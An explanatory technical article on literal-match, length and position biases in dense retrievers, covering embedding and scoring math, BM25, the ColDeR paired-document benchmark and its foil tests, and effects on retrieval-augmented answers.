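# Literal-match, length and position biases in dense retrievers

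## How a dense retriever scores a document

A dense retriever is a search model that encodes the query and each document as separate vectors, called embeddings, and ranks the documents by how close their vectors are to the query's. Older search methods count the words that a query and a document share, so they miss documents that give the right information in different words. *BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021) calls this failing the lexical gap. Dense retrievers are designed to close this gap. They often supply the search step in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a language model answers from the documents the retriever finds.

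The score measures how close the document's vector is to the query's, which doesn't always match relevance. In controlled tests, the score also rises when a document repeats the query's exact words, is short, or states the relevant fact early. Together, these cues can cause a document without the answer to rank above one that has it. Nobody programmed them in, so explaining them requires looking at how the score is produced.

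### From tokens to one vector

*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) uses the example query "What is the sister city of Leonessa?" A retriever might score this query against a document that begins "Leonessa is twinned with the French town of Gonesse". A tokenizer first splits each text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An encoder, usually a transformer network such as BERT, then computes a vector for every token. Each token's vector depends on the tokens around it, so "twinned" has a different vector here than it would in a text about siblings.

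The encoder processes the query and the document separately. This makes the method fast, because a search system can encode millions of documents in advance and store the results. However, each document's vector is then fixed before the user asks a question, so the same vector must serve a user who wants a town's population and one who wants the name of its twin town.

Pooling turns the many token vectors into one. The simplest way is to average them. If the document has $n$ tokens with vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$, mean pooling gives

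$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j .$$

Contriever, a retriever that appears in many of the bias tests, works this way. Dragon+ and RetroMAE, two others, use the vector of a special token called CLS, which stands at the start of the input and gathers information from the rest of the text. Many retrievers built on large language models use the last token's vector instead, because each token in those models draws only on the tokens before it, so only the last can draw on the whole text. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3 Embedding*, append an end-of-text token for this purpose. Kolodin, Krasnoperov and colleagues (2026), in *Giga-Embeddings*, also start from language models, but they let every token draw on the tokens before and after it, then average the token vectors.

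Two texts with quite different token vectors can have nearly the same average. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (Hara, Kurita and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using an index from 0 to 1 that is high when two texts have similar means but differently spread tokens. Over 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts, the index averaged 0.396 for plain BERT and 0.018 for GTE-base, an embedding model trained from BERT. One model, all-MiniLM-L12-v2, did worse than the network it started from. So trained encoders mostly avoid confusing whole texts with one another, but the index does not measure whether a single sentence keeps its influence inside a long document. In a plain average of $n$ tokens, each token has weight $1/n$, so the weight of "Gonesse" shrinks as the document grows.

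### Dot product and cosine

With an embedding $q$ for the query and $d$ for the document, the score is one of two quantities:

$$s_{\text{dot}} = q^\top d = \|q\|\,\|d\|\cos\theta, \qquad s_{\cos} = \frac{q^\top d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|} = \cos\theta .$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the vectors and $\|d\|$ is the magnitude of the vector $d$, not the length of the text. Cosine similarity depends only on the vectors' directions, while the dot product also multiplies by their magnitudes.

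Dot product and cosine similarity can rank the same documents differently. Let the query be $(1, 0)$, document A be $(0.8, 0.6)$ and document B be $(3, 4)$. The dot products are 0.8 for A and 3 for B, so B ranks higher. But A has magnitude 1 and B has magnitude 5, so the cosines are 0.8 and 0.6, and A ranks higher. *Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres* (2026) uses the same vector A to show that cosine ignores magnitude, since multiplying A by five leaves its cosine with $(1, 0)$ at 0.8. The arithmetic is the same for real embeddings, which have hundreds or thousands of numbers instead of two.

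Many systems normalise every embedding to magnitude 1, so the dot product equals the cosine similarity. *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026) describes a typical set-up, with CLS pooling followed by normalisation. Feng and Watanabe (2026) point out in *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* that without normalisation, the document's magnitude can affect the order of results but the query's cannot. The query's magnitude multiplies every document's score by the same factor.

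Which score ranks better has to be measured, usually with nDCG@10. This measure adds up the relevance of the top ten results, each divided by $\log_2(\text{rank}+1)$, and then divides the total by the total for the best possible order. If a query has one relevant document, nDCG@10 is 1 when that document ranks first, 0.63 when it ranks second, 0.29 when it ranks tenth, and 0 when it ranks lower. Papers often report the value multiplied by 100.

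Feng and Watanabe trained Contriever further on questions from MS MARCO, a large collection of Bing queries with judged passages, and tested it on BEIR, a benchmark of 18 retrieval datasets assembled by Thakur and colleagues. Average nDCG@10 was 41.0 with cosine and 43.5 with the dot product. On BRIGHT, a benchmark of queries that need reasoning, it was 7.4 with cosine and 12.5 with the dot product. They guess that magnitude had come to encode something useful, such as how specific a text is. But a Qwen3 model with no earlier retrieval training, trained on the same questions, reached 42.6 on BEIR with cosine and only 15.4 with the dot product. What magnitude encodes therefore depends on training, and it can include text length. When Thakur and colleagues trained two models that differed only in whether they used cosine or the dot product, the two retrieved documents of very different lengths.

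### What training rewards

Contrastive training sets the weights of the encoder. It raises the score of a query with its relevant document and lowers its score with other documents, and the standard formula for doing so is the InfoNCE loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s(q,\,d^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(q,\,d^+)/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{s(q,\,d_i^-)/\tau}} .$$

In this formula:

- $q$ is the query's embedding.
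- $d^+$ is the embedding of the document that the training data marks as relevant, the positive.
- $d_1^-, \dots, d_k^-$ are the embeddings of $k$ other documents, the negatives.
- $s$ is the similarity score, either cosine or dot product.
- $\tau$ is the temperature, a positive number. The smaller it is, the more a small difference in score counts.

The fraction is the positive's share of the total. As the share approaches 1, the loss approaches 0.

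A small change in cosine can change the loss a lot. Kolodin and colleagues train with $\tau = 0.02$. At that setting, if there is one negative and both documents have a cosine of 0.70 with the query, the positive's share is one half and the loss is 0.69. If the encoder then picks up on a feature that only the positive has, and the positive's cosine rises to 0.74, the loss drops to 0.13. The feature might be that the document answers the question, or that it contains the word "Leonessa". The reduction is the same either way because the loss depends only on the scores.

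A shortcut is a cue that correlates with relevance in the training data but does not make a document relevant. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) proves that minimising the contrastive loss does not rule out shortcuts. Under idealised conditions (evenly distributed features and a number of negatives that approaches infinity), for any given feature, an encoder that captures it and another that ignores it can both reach the minimum loss. Better optimisation alone therefore does not prevent shortcuts. In experiments with 33 encoders on images that varied in colour, shape and texture, lower loss correlated with better recognition of colour but worse recognition of shape and texture.

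The choice of negatives does make a difference. Robinson and colleagues also showed that if the positive and all the negatives share a feature, an encoder that minimises the loss discards that feature, because it doesn't help tell them apart. Harder negatives moved their encoders from colour towards shape and texture. The experiments used images, so applying the result to text is an argument by analogy, though a fairly direct one. Retrievers commonly take as negatives the documents that belong to other queries in the same training batch. Few of those will mention Leonessa, so matching the name is enough to score the positive above them. It would not be enough against a "hard" negative that is about Leonessa but omits the twin town. Zhang and colleagues train on both kinds, and leave out batch documents that score more than 0.1 above the positive, since these may well be relevant too.

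Much of this training uses MS MARCO. Thakur and colleagues report that it has 8.8 million passages and 532,761 training pairs of query and passage, and that most of its test queries have only one passage judged relevant. An encoder can use any regularity in the training pairs as a shortcut. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) argue that when answers tend to come early in the positives, as they do in MS MARCO, features tied to an early position help separate positives from negatives, and the encoder can learn them. They present this as a hypothesis that their experiments support, and do not formally analyze the training process.

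### BM25, where the controls are visible

The standard keyword formula, BM25, makes a useful comparison because it has to deal with repetition and length as well. In the version that *Off the Beaten Path* (2016) gives, the score is a sum over the words $t$ that occur in both query and document:

$$\text{BM25}(q,d) = \sum_{t \in q \cap d} \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{N - n_t + 0.5}{n_t + 0.5}\right) \cdot \frac{f_t\,(k_1 + 1)}{f_t + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)} .$$

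$N$ is the number of documents in the collection and $n_t$ is the number that contain the word, so the logarithm gives rare words more weight. $f_t$ is how often the word occurs in this document, $|d|$ is the document's length in words, and $L$ is the average document length. The engineer sets the constants $k_1$ and $b$; *Off the Beaten Path* uses $k_1 = 1.2$ and $b = 0.75$. With those values, the second factor works out as follows.

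| Occurrences of the word | Half the average length | Average length | Twice the average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.38 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 2.05 | 1.96 | 1.82 |

Each column shows how the effect of repetition is limited. In a document of average length, ten mentions count for about twice as much as one, and no number of mentions can raise the factor above $k_1 + 1$, or 2.2. Each row shows how the factor changes with document length.

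BM25 also favours repeated words and short documents, but a number in its formula sets the size of each preference. Setting $b$ to 0 switches off the length adjustment, and Thakur and colleagues ran BM25 with a milder setting of 0.4. Moving a sentence from the top of a document to the bottom does not change the BM25 score. In a dense retriever, any allowance for length or repetition is spread over millions of network weights, so nobody can see how large it is or reduce it by changing a constant.

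BM25's controls are visible, but that does not make its scores a better measure of relevance than a dense retriever's. BM25 does not count "twinned" as a match for "sister city", so a page on Leonessa's geography can score as well as the page that names Gonesse as its twin town.

### Other ways to match, and a second stage

Two common designs avoid compressing a document into one vector. Late interaction keeps one vector per token. ColBERT, the best-known example, finds the most similar document token for each query token and adds up those similarities, which takes more storage and computation than a single vector does. A cross-encoder reranker processes the query and the document together as one text. Zhang and colleagues' reranker is a language model that compares how likely "yes" and "no" are as the next word when prompted to judge whether the document fits the query.

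A reranker is too slow to score a whole collection, so it usually reorders a short list that a faster model has fetched. The tests in *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026) use a list of 100 candidates. Reranking corrects many ordering errors, but a document that the retriever ranked 101st never reaches the reranker or, in a RAG system, the language model.

### When a preference is a bias

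Some of these preferences are justified. A document that contains the word "Leonessa" is more likely to answer a question about Leonessa than one that does not. Length can also be informative. In Touché-2020, a BEIR dataset of arguments on debate questions, Thakur and colleagues found that the documents with the highest relevance grades were mostly the longer ones, while in other datasets the shorter ones did better. A retriever that favours long texts on Touché-2020 may have learned a real pattern in the dataset.

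Correlations in a benchmark cannot settle the question either, because the benchmark may have the same bias. Its makers often use keyword search to choose which documents people will judge, so a relevant document that lacks the query's words may go unjudged and count as irrelevant. When Thakur and colleagues added the missing judgments to the TREC-COVID dataset, the scores of methods that do not rely on keywords improved markedly.

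A retriever's preference for a cue is a bias in either of two cases. The first is when changing the cue changes the score even though relevance stays the same. Fayyaz and colleagues test this with pairs of documents that contain the same answer sentence, placed first in one and last in the other. If the version with the answer first scores higher across many queries, relevance cannot be the reason. The second case is when the cue outweighs relevance, so that a document with the cue but no answer scores above one with the answer. Their foils (documents built to do this) very often score higher in this way.

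It is easier to keep relevance fixed when moving a sentence than when changing a name. For the query "When was Seyhun born?", one document calls the man "Seyhun" and its partner calls him "Houshang Seyhoun". A person who knew nothing else might reasonably be a little less sure that the second document was about the right man, so some drop in score would be fair. Favoring short documents may also be reasonable, since many users would rather have one sentence that answers their question than the same sentence followed by a page of plot summary. Ranking the shorter document first may do no harm if both contain the answer, but it is clearly harmful if the shorter one lacks it.

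## Paired documents that test each cue alone and together

Natural documents differ in length, wording, layout and subject at once, so an ordinary benchmark score can show that a retriever ranked the wrong document first, but not which property of that document caused the error. Fayyaz and colleagues therefore built ColDeR, a benchmark of document pairs that mostly differ in one cue at a time, and published it at the ACL conference in July 2025. In *Masking or Mitigating?* (2026), Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues call it the only open resource they know of that controls several cues this way.

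### Sixty errors on a heatmap

A preliminary step was to look at real mistakes. Fayyaz and colleagues examined 60 retrieval errors with heatmaps that colour each token by its effect on the score. The colours come from DecompX, a method that follows each token's contribution through the layers of a transformer to the final vector. If those contributions are vectors $c_1, \dots, c_n$ that add up to the document's embedding $d$, the dot product splits up in the same way:

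$$q^\top d = \sum_{j=1}^{n} q^\top c_j .$$

The $j$-th term is the part of the score that comes from token $j$, and it can be negative.

They then labelled the 60 errors by hand, giving some more than one label. The most common label was a long document (33 errors), followed by a missing answer (19), literal matching (11), repetition (6), and position and numbers (2 each).

Sixty errors is a small sample, and the labels depend on someone's reading of the heatmap's colours. Position bias is especially hard to spot this way, because a heatmap shows only what a sentence added to the score where it stood. Finding out what it would have added at the top of the document requires moving the sentence and scoring the document again.

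### From an annotated fact to a query

The pairs come from Re-DocRED, a dataset for relation extraction, the task of finding facts in text. Each fact has a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, such as *Assassin's Creed Unity*, publisher, Ubisoft. The annotations also record which sentence supports the fact and where the document mentions each entity, including mentions under other names.

A template turns the fact into a query. For the relation "publisher" it is "Who is the publisher of ___?", with the head entity in the blank, and the tail entity is the answer. Fayyaz and colleagues wrote templates for 51 relations, from dates of birth to record labels. Because the annotations show which sentences mention which entity, a program can sort sentences into types and assemble documents from them:

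- **E** is an evidence sentence, which contains both the head entity and the answer.
- **H** is a sentence that names the head entity but does not contain the answer.
- **N** is a neutral sentence from the same document, with neither of them.
- **U** is a sentence from an unrelated document.

| Test | First document | Second document |
|---|---|---|
| Answer presence | E, then N sentences | H, then the same N sentences |
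| Position | E, then N sentences | N sentences, then E |
| Brevity | E alone | E, then N sentences |
| Repetition | E, H, H | E, N, N |
| Foil | the name twice, then H | four U, E, the same four U |

The test of literal names keeps the sentences and swaps the names in them, so it does not fit the table.

This method depends on complete annotations. If a true fact has no label, a sentence of type H may still contain the answer. DocRED, the dataset's first version, was known to have this problem, and its revision, Re-DocRED, adds many of the missing facts. Fayyaz and colleagues accept that some errors remain and treat them as minor noise.

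The queries are less varied than the number of templates suggests. Each names an entity and asks for a single fact about it, so ColDeR has no queries like "why does my bread collapse" and no searches for arguments on both sides of a dispute. Some are also worded in ways few people would type, such as "Where is Los Angeles located in or next to a body of water?", which Goyal and colleagues print as an example.

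### What a paired t-test measures

For each query, the retriever scores both documents of the pair. Call the difference $\delta_i = s(q_i, D_1) - s(q_i, D_2)$. If the retriever has no preference, the differences should average out near zero. The t statistic compares their average with how much they vary:

$$t = \frac{\bar\delta}{s_\delta / \sqrt{n}} .$$

Here $\bar\delta$ is the mean difference, $s_\delta$ is the standard deviation of the differences, and $n$ is the number of pairs. Fayyaz and colleagues use 250 pairs when they compare the biases with one another. A positive $t$ means the first document scores higher on average. With 250 pairs, a $t$ above about 1.97 or below about −1.97 is significant at the usual 5% level.

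One reason to use $t$ is that retrievers score on different scales. A dot product of 1.5 might be high for one model and unremarkable for another, but multiplying all of a model's scores by ten leaves its $t$ unchanged. Some queries also score high with every document, and taking the difference within each pair removes that effect.

A drawback of $t$ is that it grows with the number of pairs, so it does not measure the size of a preference. Dividing it by $\sqrt{250}$, about 15.8, gives the mean difference in standard deviations. If the differences follow a bell curve, this also gives the share of pairs in which the first document wins. A $t$ of 5 then corresponds to winning about 62% of the pairs, a $t$ of 15 to 83%, and a $t$ of 40 to more than 99%. All three values are overwhelming evidence that some preference exists, but they differ greatly in how often that preference would decide a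 ranking.

The main comparisons cover six retrievers. Two are Contriever before and after further training on MS MARCO, and both average their token vectors. The other four use the CLS vector: RetroMAE, Dragon+, Dragon RoBERTa, and COCO-DR, which is designed to handle texts unlike its training data.

### The answer itself

It makes sense to test answer presence first, since it is the cue that should matter. In the answer-presence pairs, one document has a sentence that contains the answer, and the other has a sentence that names the same entity without giving the answer. For the query about *Assassin's Creed Unity*, the first document could have the sentence that names Ubisoft as publisher, and the second could have the sentence about the game's mixed reviews.

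The retrievers do distinguish documents that contain the answer from those that don't. Fayyaz and colleagues call the distinction acceptable, but weaker than one would expect from models meant to find answers. Their abstract describes retrievers as favouring surface cues "all while ignoring the answer's presence", but their own test does not support that wording. The answer's presence raises a document's score, though other cues raise it more.

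### The answer first or last

For the query "Which country is Wonyong Sung a citizen of?", one document opens with a sentence that identifies Wonyong Sung as a South Korean professor of electronic engineering, followed by neutral sentences. The other document has the same sentences, with the first moved to the end. Both contain the same words, so neither length nor vocabulary can explain a difference in score.

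All the models Fayyaz and colleagues tested favoured the version with the answer first. When they tried the evidence sentence at positions in between, scores were again lower the further into the document it appeared. Scores dropped most for Dragon RoBERTa and Contriever-MSMARCO, and less for Dragon+ and RetroMAE. Dragon+ started from RetroMAE's weights and Dragon RoBERTa from RoBERTa's, so the network a model starts from might affect the size of the drop, though four models are far too few to establish this.

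This is the cleanest of the single-cue tests, but it has a small flaw because moving a sentence can make a text less coherent. "It first aired on the Fox network" makes sense after a sentence that names an episode and much less sense before it. A document that opens with neutral sentences may therefore have pronouns with nothing to refer to, and a model trained on well-formed text might score it lower for that reason. The effect is probably modest, but the test as built can't separate it from a preference for early answers.

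### Two names for one entity

Re-DocRED records the different names a document uses for an entity, so a program can rewrite every mention in its shortest or longest form ("NYC" or "New York City"). It can do the same to the query. This gives four combinations of query and document, and Fayyaz and colleagues compared those whose name forms match with those whose forms differ.

| Matching pair | Mismatched pair | Contriever-MSMARCO | Dragon+ |
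|---|---|---|---|
| Long query, long document | Long query, short document | 21.05 | 21.04 |
| Long query, long document | Short query, long document | 22.04 | 13.40 |
| Short query, short document | Long query, short document | 4.62 | 9.04 |
| Short query, short document | Short query, long document | 14.37 | 16.62 |

Every $t$ is positive, so matching names scored higher on average in every row. But a retriever ranks documents for one query at a time, and only the first and last rows hold the query fixed. The two middle rows compare scores from different queries. They show that changing the query's wording changes the score, but that difference doesn't affect any ranking. Fayyaz and colleagues continue with the last comparison, for which the other four models had $t$ values between 13.3 and 17.2.

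Length cannot explain the preference for the document with the matching name in both the first and last rows. Writing "New York City" for "NYC" throughout a document makes it longer, so the matching document is the shorter one in the last row but the longer one in the first. It wins in both rows, by a larger margin in the first.

Matching names explain only part of the margin. Pairs where the query and document both used the long name scored higher than pairs where both used the short one, with $t$ between 16.4 and 19.6 for four models, 4.99 for Dragon+, and an insignificant 1.75 for Dragon RoBERTa. Both combinations match exactly, but the long name gives the model more tokens to match. Fayyaz and colleagues left the long names out of their later comparisons because several overlapping tokens can act like a repeated word.

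With 250 pairs, 14.37 and 16.62 correspond to the document with the matching name scoring higher roughly 82% and 85% of the time, if the differences are normally distributed. Some of those preferences are justified because the two names may not refer to the same man, as with "Seyhun" and "Houshang Seyhoun". Other variants, such as "US" and "United States", clearly mean the same thing, but ColDeR does not report the two kinds separately.

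### One sentence or a whole document

The brevity test compares a document containing only an evidence sentence with one where neutral sentences follow that same sentence. For "What series is Lost Verizon part of?", the short document is one sentence identifying "Lost Verizon" as an episode of *The Simpsons*. The long document adds the air date and the plot.

The preference for the single line was strong in every model. It is likely to be somewhat stronger in practice, because the long document in these pairs has its evidence at the top, where evidence counted most in the position test. A long document with the answer in the middle would be at a disadvantage for both its length and the answer's position.

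Fayyaz and colleagues attribute the preference to dilution, in which unrelated sentences pull the document's vector away from the evidence. Their pairs cannot test this explanation against others, because adding neutral sentences both lengthens the document and lowers the share of it that concerns the query. Comparing neutral additions with equally long ones about the head entity would separate the two effects, but the latter would repeat the entity's name, which is another cue.

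### More mentions of the name

The repetition test compares two three-sentence documents that begin with the same evidence sentence. The other two sentences repeat the entity's name in one document but not in the other. For "Where was James Paul Maher born?", the evidence is that Maher, "Born in Brooklyn, New York", graduated from a local academy. The repetitive version adds that James Paul Maher was a US Representative from New York and that Maher won election as a Democrat. The other version describes how he entered the hatter's trade in Danbury, Connecticut, referring to him as "he".

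The retrievers preferred the version with more mentions, but this was the weakest of the four biases. Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that models are slightly more robust to repetition than to the other cues.

The Maher example also shows why even this weaker result needs care. The evidence sentence gives only his surname, and the construction removes every other mention of him from the second document, so the query's full name appears only in the repetitive one. A reader given only the second document would know that somebody called Maher came from Brooklyn, but would have to guess which Maher. The additional mentions in this pair help identify him, and part of the preference for them could be literal matching of the full name. A cleaner test would use the full name in the evidence sentence and vary how often it recurs.

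A second analysis grouped documents by length and by number of mentions of the head entity. The average score rose with mentions and fell with length. Longer documents have more room to repeat the name, so a simple plot of score against mentions would mix the gain from repetition with the loss from length. Even among documents of similar length, though, those that mention an entity more often are likely to be more relevant to a question about it, so the paired documents are better evidence of a bias than these averages.

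### Comparing the cues

Fayyaz and colleagues rank brevity, literal names and position as the most serious problems, ahead of repetition. Goyal and colleagues reran the four tests with 200 pairs for each cue. They used the same six retrievers, except that the late-interaction model ColBERTv2 replaced the untuned Contriever. Of the 24 combinations of retriever and cue, 21 showed a significant bias after correcting for multiple tests.

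Averaged over the six retrievers, the size of $t$ was 15.57 for brevity, 5.28 for position and 5.17 for repetition. The average over all four cues was 8.72, which implies about 8.9 for literal names. Brevity is again clearly the strongest cue, but position is now level with repetition. If the score differences follow a bell curve, an average of about 5 from 200 pairs means the favoured version wins only about 64% of the time. The average across cues also differed between models, at 4.09 for COCO-DR and 10.72 for Dragon RoBERTa.

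This ranking is less informative than it looks, because the tests change their cues by different amounts. The brevity test compares one sentence with an entire document, while the repetition test replaces two sentences with two others. A larger change will usually produce a larger $t$, and there is no common unit for comparing the size of a change such as removing a paragraph with that of adding a name. It is reasonable to conclude that all four preferences exist in these models, but not that brevity is three times as strong as position.

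Goyal and colleagues also computed rank correlations between each retriever's scores and four features of the documents, which put the cues in a different order, with literal matching first. The absolute correlation, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1, was 0.43 for word overlap with the query, 0.36 for length, 0.21 for how often the query's words recur and 0.11 for the relative position of the answer. But their overlap measure also depends on length, because it divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words in the two texts together. If a document contains all six words of a query and has 20 distinct words, the overlap is 0.30. With 100 distinct words it is 0.06, although the match is just as complete. Some of the 0.43 is therefore likely to reflect a preference for shorter documents.

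The t statistic can also fall without any improvement in the retriever. Its denominator contains the standard deviation of the differences, so noisier differences make $t$ smaller. When Goyal and colleagues had a language model reword the queries, the average $t$ dropped by more than half, but the scores became more correlated with position and repetition.

Raw score differences would help, but ColDeR's single-cue tests do not include them. Yu and colleagues report them in their own position test, for retrievers they trained from BERT and ModernBERT. As they moved the evidence through ten positions, the average cosine changed by 0.002 to 0.03, depending on the model. A change of 0.03 can move a document from first place to twentieth if the next twenty documents lie within 0.03 of each other, but it does not affect the ranking if the nearest other document is 0.1 away.

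### All the cues against the answer

Both documents contain the answer in all the tests so far except the one for answer presence. In the foil test, the document with the favoured cues does not contain the answer.

For "Who is the publisher of Assassin's Creed Unity?", the foil consists of the game's title twice, followed by a sentence about its mixed reviews. It is short, starts with the query's exact words, and names the entity three times. The competing document has four sentences about Isa, a town in the Nigerian state of Sokoto, then the evidence sentence, which names Ubisoft as the publisher, then the same four sentences again.

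Fayyaz and colleagues count a success when the document with the evidence scores higher than the other one, so guessing would succeed half the time. They ran the test on 250 pairs, using the usual six models plus ColBERTv2 and ReasonIR-8B, a much larger retriever trained for queries that need reasoning.

| Model | Evidence preferred | Pairs out of 250 | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.4% | 1 | −34.58 |
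| RetroMAE | 0.4% | 1 | −41.49 |
| Contriever-MSMARCO | 0.8% | 2 | −42.25 |
| Dragon RoBERTa | 0.8% | 2 | −36.53 |
| Dragon+ | 1.2% | 3 | −40.94 |
| COCO-DR | 2.4% | 6 | −32.92 |
| ColBERTv2 | 7.6% | 19 | −20.96 |
| ReasonIR-8B | 8.0% | 20 | −36.92 |

An early preprint reported the result as "less than 3%", which is correct for the first six models. The published version covers all eight models and reports "less than 10%".

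The percentages are more useful than the $t$ values here. ReasonIR-8B has a more extreme $t$ than COCO-DR, yet it chose the evidence more than three times as often. If its differences followed a bell curve, its $t$ would imply a success rate of about 1%, but the actual rate was 8%.

Models that average token vectors and models that use the CLS vector all did badly, so the failure does not depend on one way of pooling. ColBERTv2 did badly too, so the failure does not require pooling into one vector. This is a little surprising, because ColBERTv2 matches token by token, and the evidence document has both the game's title and the word "published", while the foil has only the title. The title's tokens may get different vectors when eight sentences about a Nigerian town surround them, but the experiment does not test that.

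Goyal and colleagues reran the foils for three of the models and got 0.0% for RetroMAE, 0.8% for Contriever-MSMARCO and 2.0% for COCO-DR. The RetroMAE and COCO-DR figures each differ from the originals by one pair out of 250. The result is therefore easy to reproduce, but the rerun used the same benchmark and models, so it doesn't show whether different documents would give a different result.

### What the foils leave open

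The main difficulty with the foil test is that eight of the nine sentences in the evidence document are about a town in Nigeria, while the whole foil is about the game. Someone sorting the two documents by subject would correctly file the foil under *Assassin's Creed* and the evidence document under Nigerian geography. An embedding that represents a text's overall subject has to do something similar. The subject and the surface cues therefore both favor the foil over the document that contains the answer, and a bad result is partly what we should expect from embeddings that summarize each text well.

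That is still a fault in a retriever. The user wanted to know the publisher, and only one of the two documents names it. Real pages that mix subjects, such as news round-ups, meeting minutes and long lists, are common. But few bury a sentence in two identical copies of a passage on something else, and many search systems cut documents into short passages before encoding them, which removes much of the surrounding text.

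The foil test does not compare the foil with the evidence sentence in the middle of that sentence's own article. This would be a more natural comparison because both documents would be about the game, and a preference for the foil would be much harder to excuse. The test also does not remove the cues from the foil one at a time, for instance by naming the game once instead of three times, so we cannot tell how much each cue contributed or whether they reinforce each other. The data show that the cues together are enough to produce the result, which Fayyaz and colleagues describe as an interplay of biases. They do not show an interaction, in which the combined effect exceeds the sum of the separate ones.

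It also matters how often such a foil would turn up. Fayyaz and colleagues ran the same six retrievers in an ordinary search, with 7,170 queries from their refined version of Re-DocRED and a collection of 105,925 documents. The retrievers' nDCG@10 was between 0.48 and 0.55, and they placed between 53% and 63% of the relevant documents in the top ten. These results are mediocre, but far above the 1% with the foil. Since a relevant document usually reaches the top ten among about a hundred thousand ordinary documents but almost always ranks below a single foil, foils must be very unlike the documents in the collection.

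The two tests also rank the models differently. Of the six, Dragon+ did best in the ordinary search and COCO-DR did worst, but COCO-DR did best on the foils. The models differed by only a few pairs on the foils, so their exact order there means little. Still, a retriever's benchmark score does not indicate how well it resists foils.

The foil result is best read as a worst case. It shows that these retrievers have no reliable safeguard against a short, repetitive document that is on topic but doesn't contain the answer. Tests on natural documents are needed to measure how often ordinary users encounter such documents.

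### What reaches the language model

In a RAG system, a bad ranking matters only if it changes the final answer. Fayyaz and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a query and one document, then had GPT-4o judge the replies against the known answer.

With the evidence document, GPT-4o-mini answered 88.0% of the queries correctly and GPT-4o 93.6%. The off-topic sentences hardly interfered. These results are a useful check on the foil test because they show that a model that processes the query and the document together can find the answer.

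With the foil, accuracy fell to slightly below its level with no document. Both models had learned many facts of this kind in training and could have answered without the document's help. Accuracy fell because they sometimes replied that the document did not provide the information, which the scoring counts as a failure. In a medical or legal setting, that reply may well be what the user wants, and it is certainly better than a confident guess.

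The worst results came from documents that had the favoured cues and also contained a false answer. Five of the six retrievers scored these above the evidence document every time, and Contriever did so 98.8% of the time. Language models given these documents tended to repeat the false answer, and Fayyaz and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 34% compared with giving no document.

Each of these trials used a single document, whereas a RAG system normally passes several to the language model. If the foil ranks first and the evidence third, the model receives both and may well answer correctly. The harm is much greater if documents like the foil fill all the places, a possibility that Fayyaz and colleagues mention but did not test. Goyal and colleagues did not examine generated answers, but they point out that a language model could weaken or amplify a retriever's bias.

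### Newer models

Most of the retrievers in ColDeR's tests are small BERT-style networks from 2021 to 2023. ReasonIR-8B is the only one built on a large language model, and it was run only on the foil test. Its 8.0% result is evidence, though from only one model, that scale and a different training recipe do not remove the problem. The April 2026 rerun by Goyal and colleagues used only the older networks and ColBERTv2. Neither study includes retrievers like Qwen3 Embedding.

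A related experiment covers newer designs, at least for wording. *Fact or Facsimile?* (Wu, Zeng and Ding, 2025) tested whether 12 embedding models made from large language models could pick the true completion of a statement from four options. They typically scored 25% to 35%, where guessing gives 25%. The language models they were made from scored 60% to 70% on the same questions, so the knowledge was there before the conversion and much less accessible afterwards.

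They then had GPT-4.1 reword each correct completion without changing its meaning. More than two-thirds of the choices that had been right became wrong, and overall accuracy fell to about a third of its original level. For a model that started at 33%, that is about 11%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The models must therefore have been drawn towards the wrong options, which suggests that much of their original score came from the wording of the correct ones.

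For literal wording, this result is in the same direction as the one from the name-swapping pairs, and it comes from a generation of models that those pairs did not cover. It does not replicate ColDeR, because choosing a true statement over false ones is a different task from finding a document that answers a question, and four completions of the same sentence are much more alike than most documents in a search. Rewording may also have changed the length of the correct option along with its vocabulary.

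## How exact word matches enter an embedding score

In the name-swapping pairs, retrievers favoured documents that used the same form of a name as the query. Directions in the embedding space can correspond to particular words, closely enough that a program can recover words from a vector. This partly explains how comparing two embeddings can reward a shared word such as "Leonessa", even though no single number in an embedding stands for that word.

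### Reading words out of a vector

BERT learned language by filling in blanks. In that training, a component called the masked-language-model head turned the vector $h$ at each blank into a probability for every token in BERT's vocabulary:

$$P(i \mid h) = \frac{\exp\left(v_i^\top g(h)\right)}{\sum_{j}\exp\left(v_j^\top g(h)\right)} .$$

Here $v_i$ is BERT's stored vector for token $i$, and $g$ is a small learned transformation. A token is likely when its stored vector has a large dot product with $g(h)$.

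A retriever doesn't need this head, so training leaves it aside. Ram, Bezalel and colleagues (2022), in *What Are You Token About?*, put it back on DPR, a 2020 retriever that started from BERT. Their method, vocabulary projection, has four steps:

1. Encode the question as usual, which gives the embedding $e_q$.
2. Pass $e_q$ through BERT's original head, with no further training.
3. Sort the vocabulary by probability and read off the top tokens.
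4. Do the same with the passage's embedding $e_p$, and compare the two lists.

For the question "where do the great lakes meet the ocean", the top tokens were "lakes", "lake", "shore" and "ocean", and the list for the passage that answers it also began with "lakes" and "lake". The lists weren't guaranteed to make sense, because the head was trained on vectors at masked positions rather than vectors that summarize a passage, and the encoder's weights had changed since then.

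Ram and colleagues examined the content words shared by questions and their passages in Natural Questions, a set of real search questions paired with Wikipedia passages. Of these shared tokens, 63% were among the question's top 20 tokens and 53% were among the passage's. In BERT before retrieval training, the figures were 16% and 8%. So contrastive training had moved the shared words up the rankings, although its loss function does not involve the vocabulary.

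The passage encoder also ranks some of a passage's words higher than others. In the passage lists, the mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1/rank over a set of tokens) was 3.0% for all of a passage's tokens and 26.1% for those that also occurred in the question. These are the values we would get if every token ranked about 33rd or about 4th, respectively. Since the encoder never sees the question, it has in effect learned to predict which of the passage's words people will ask about.

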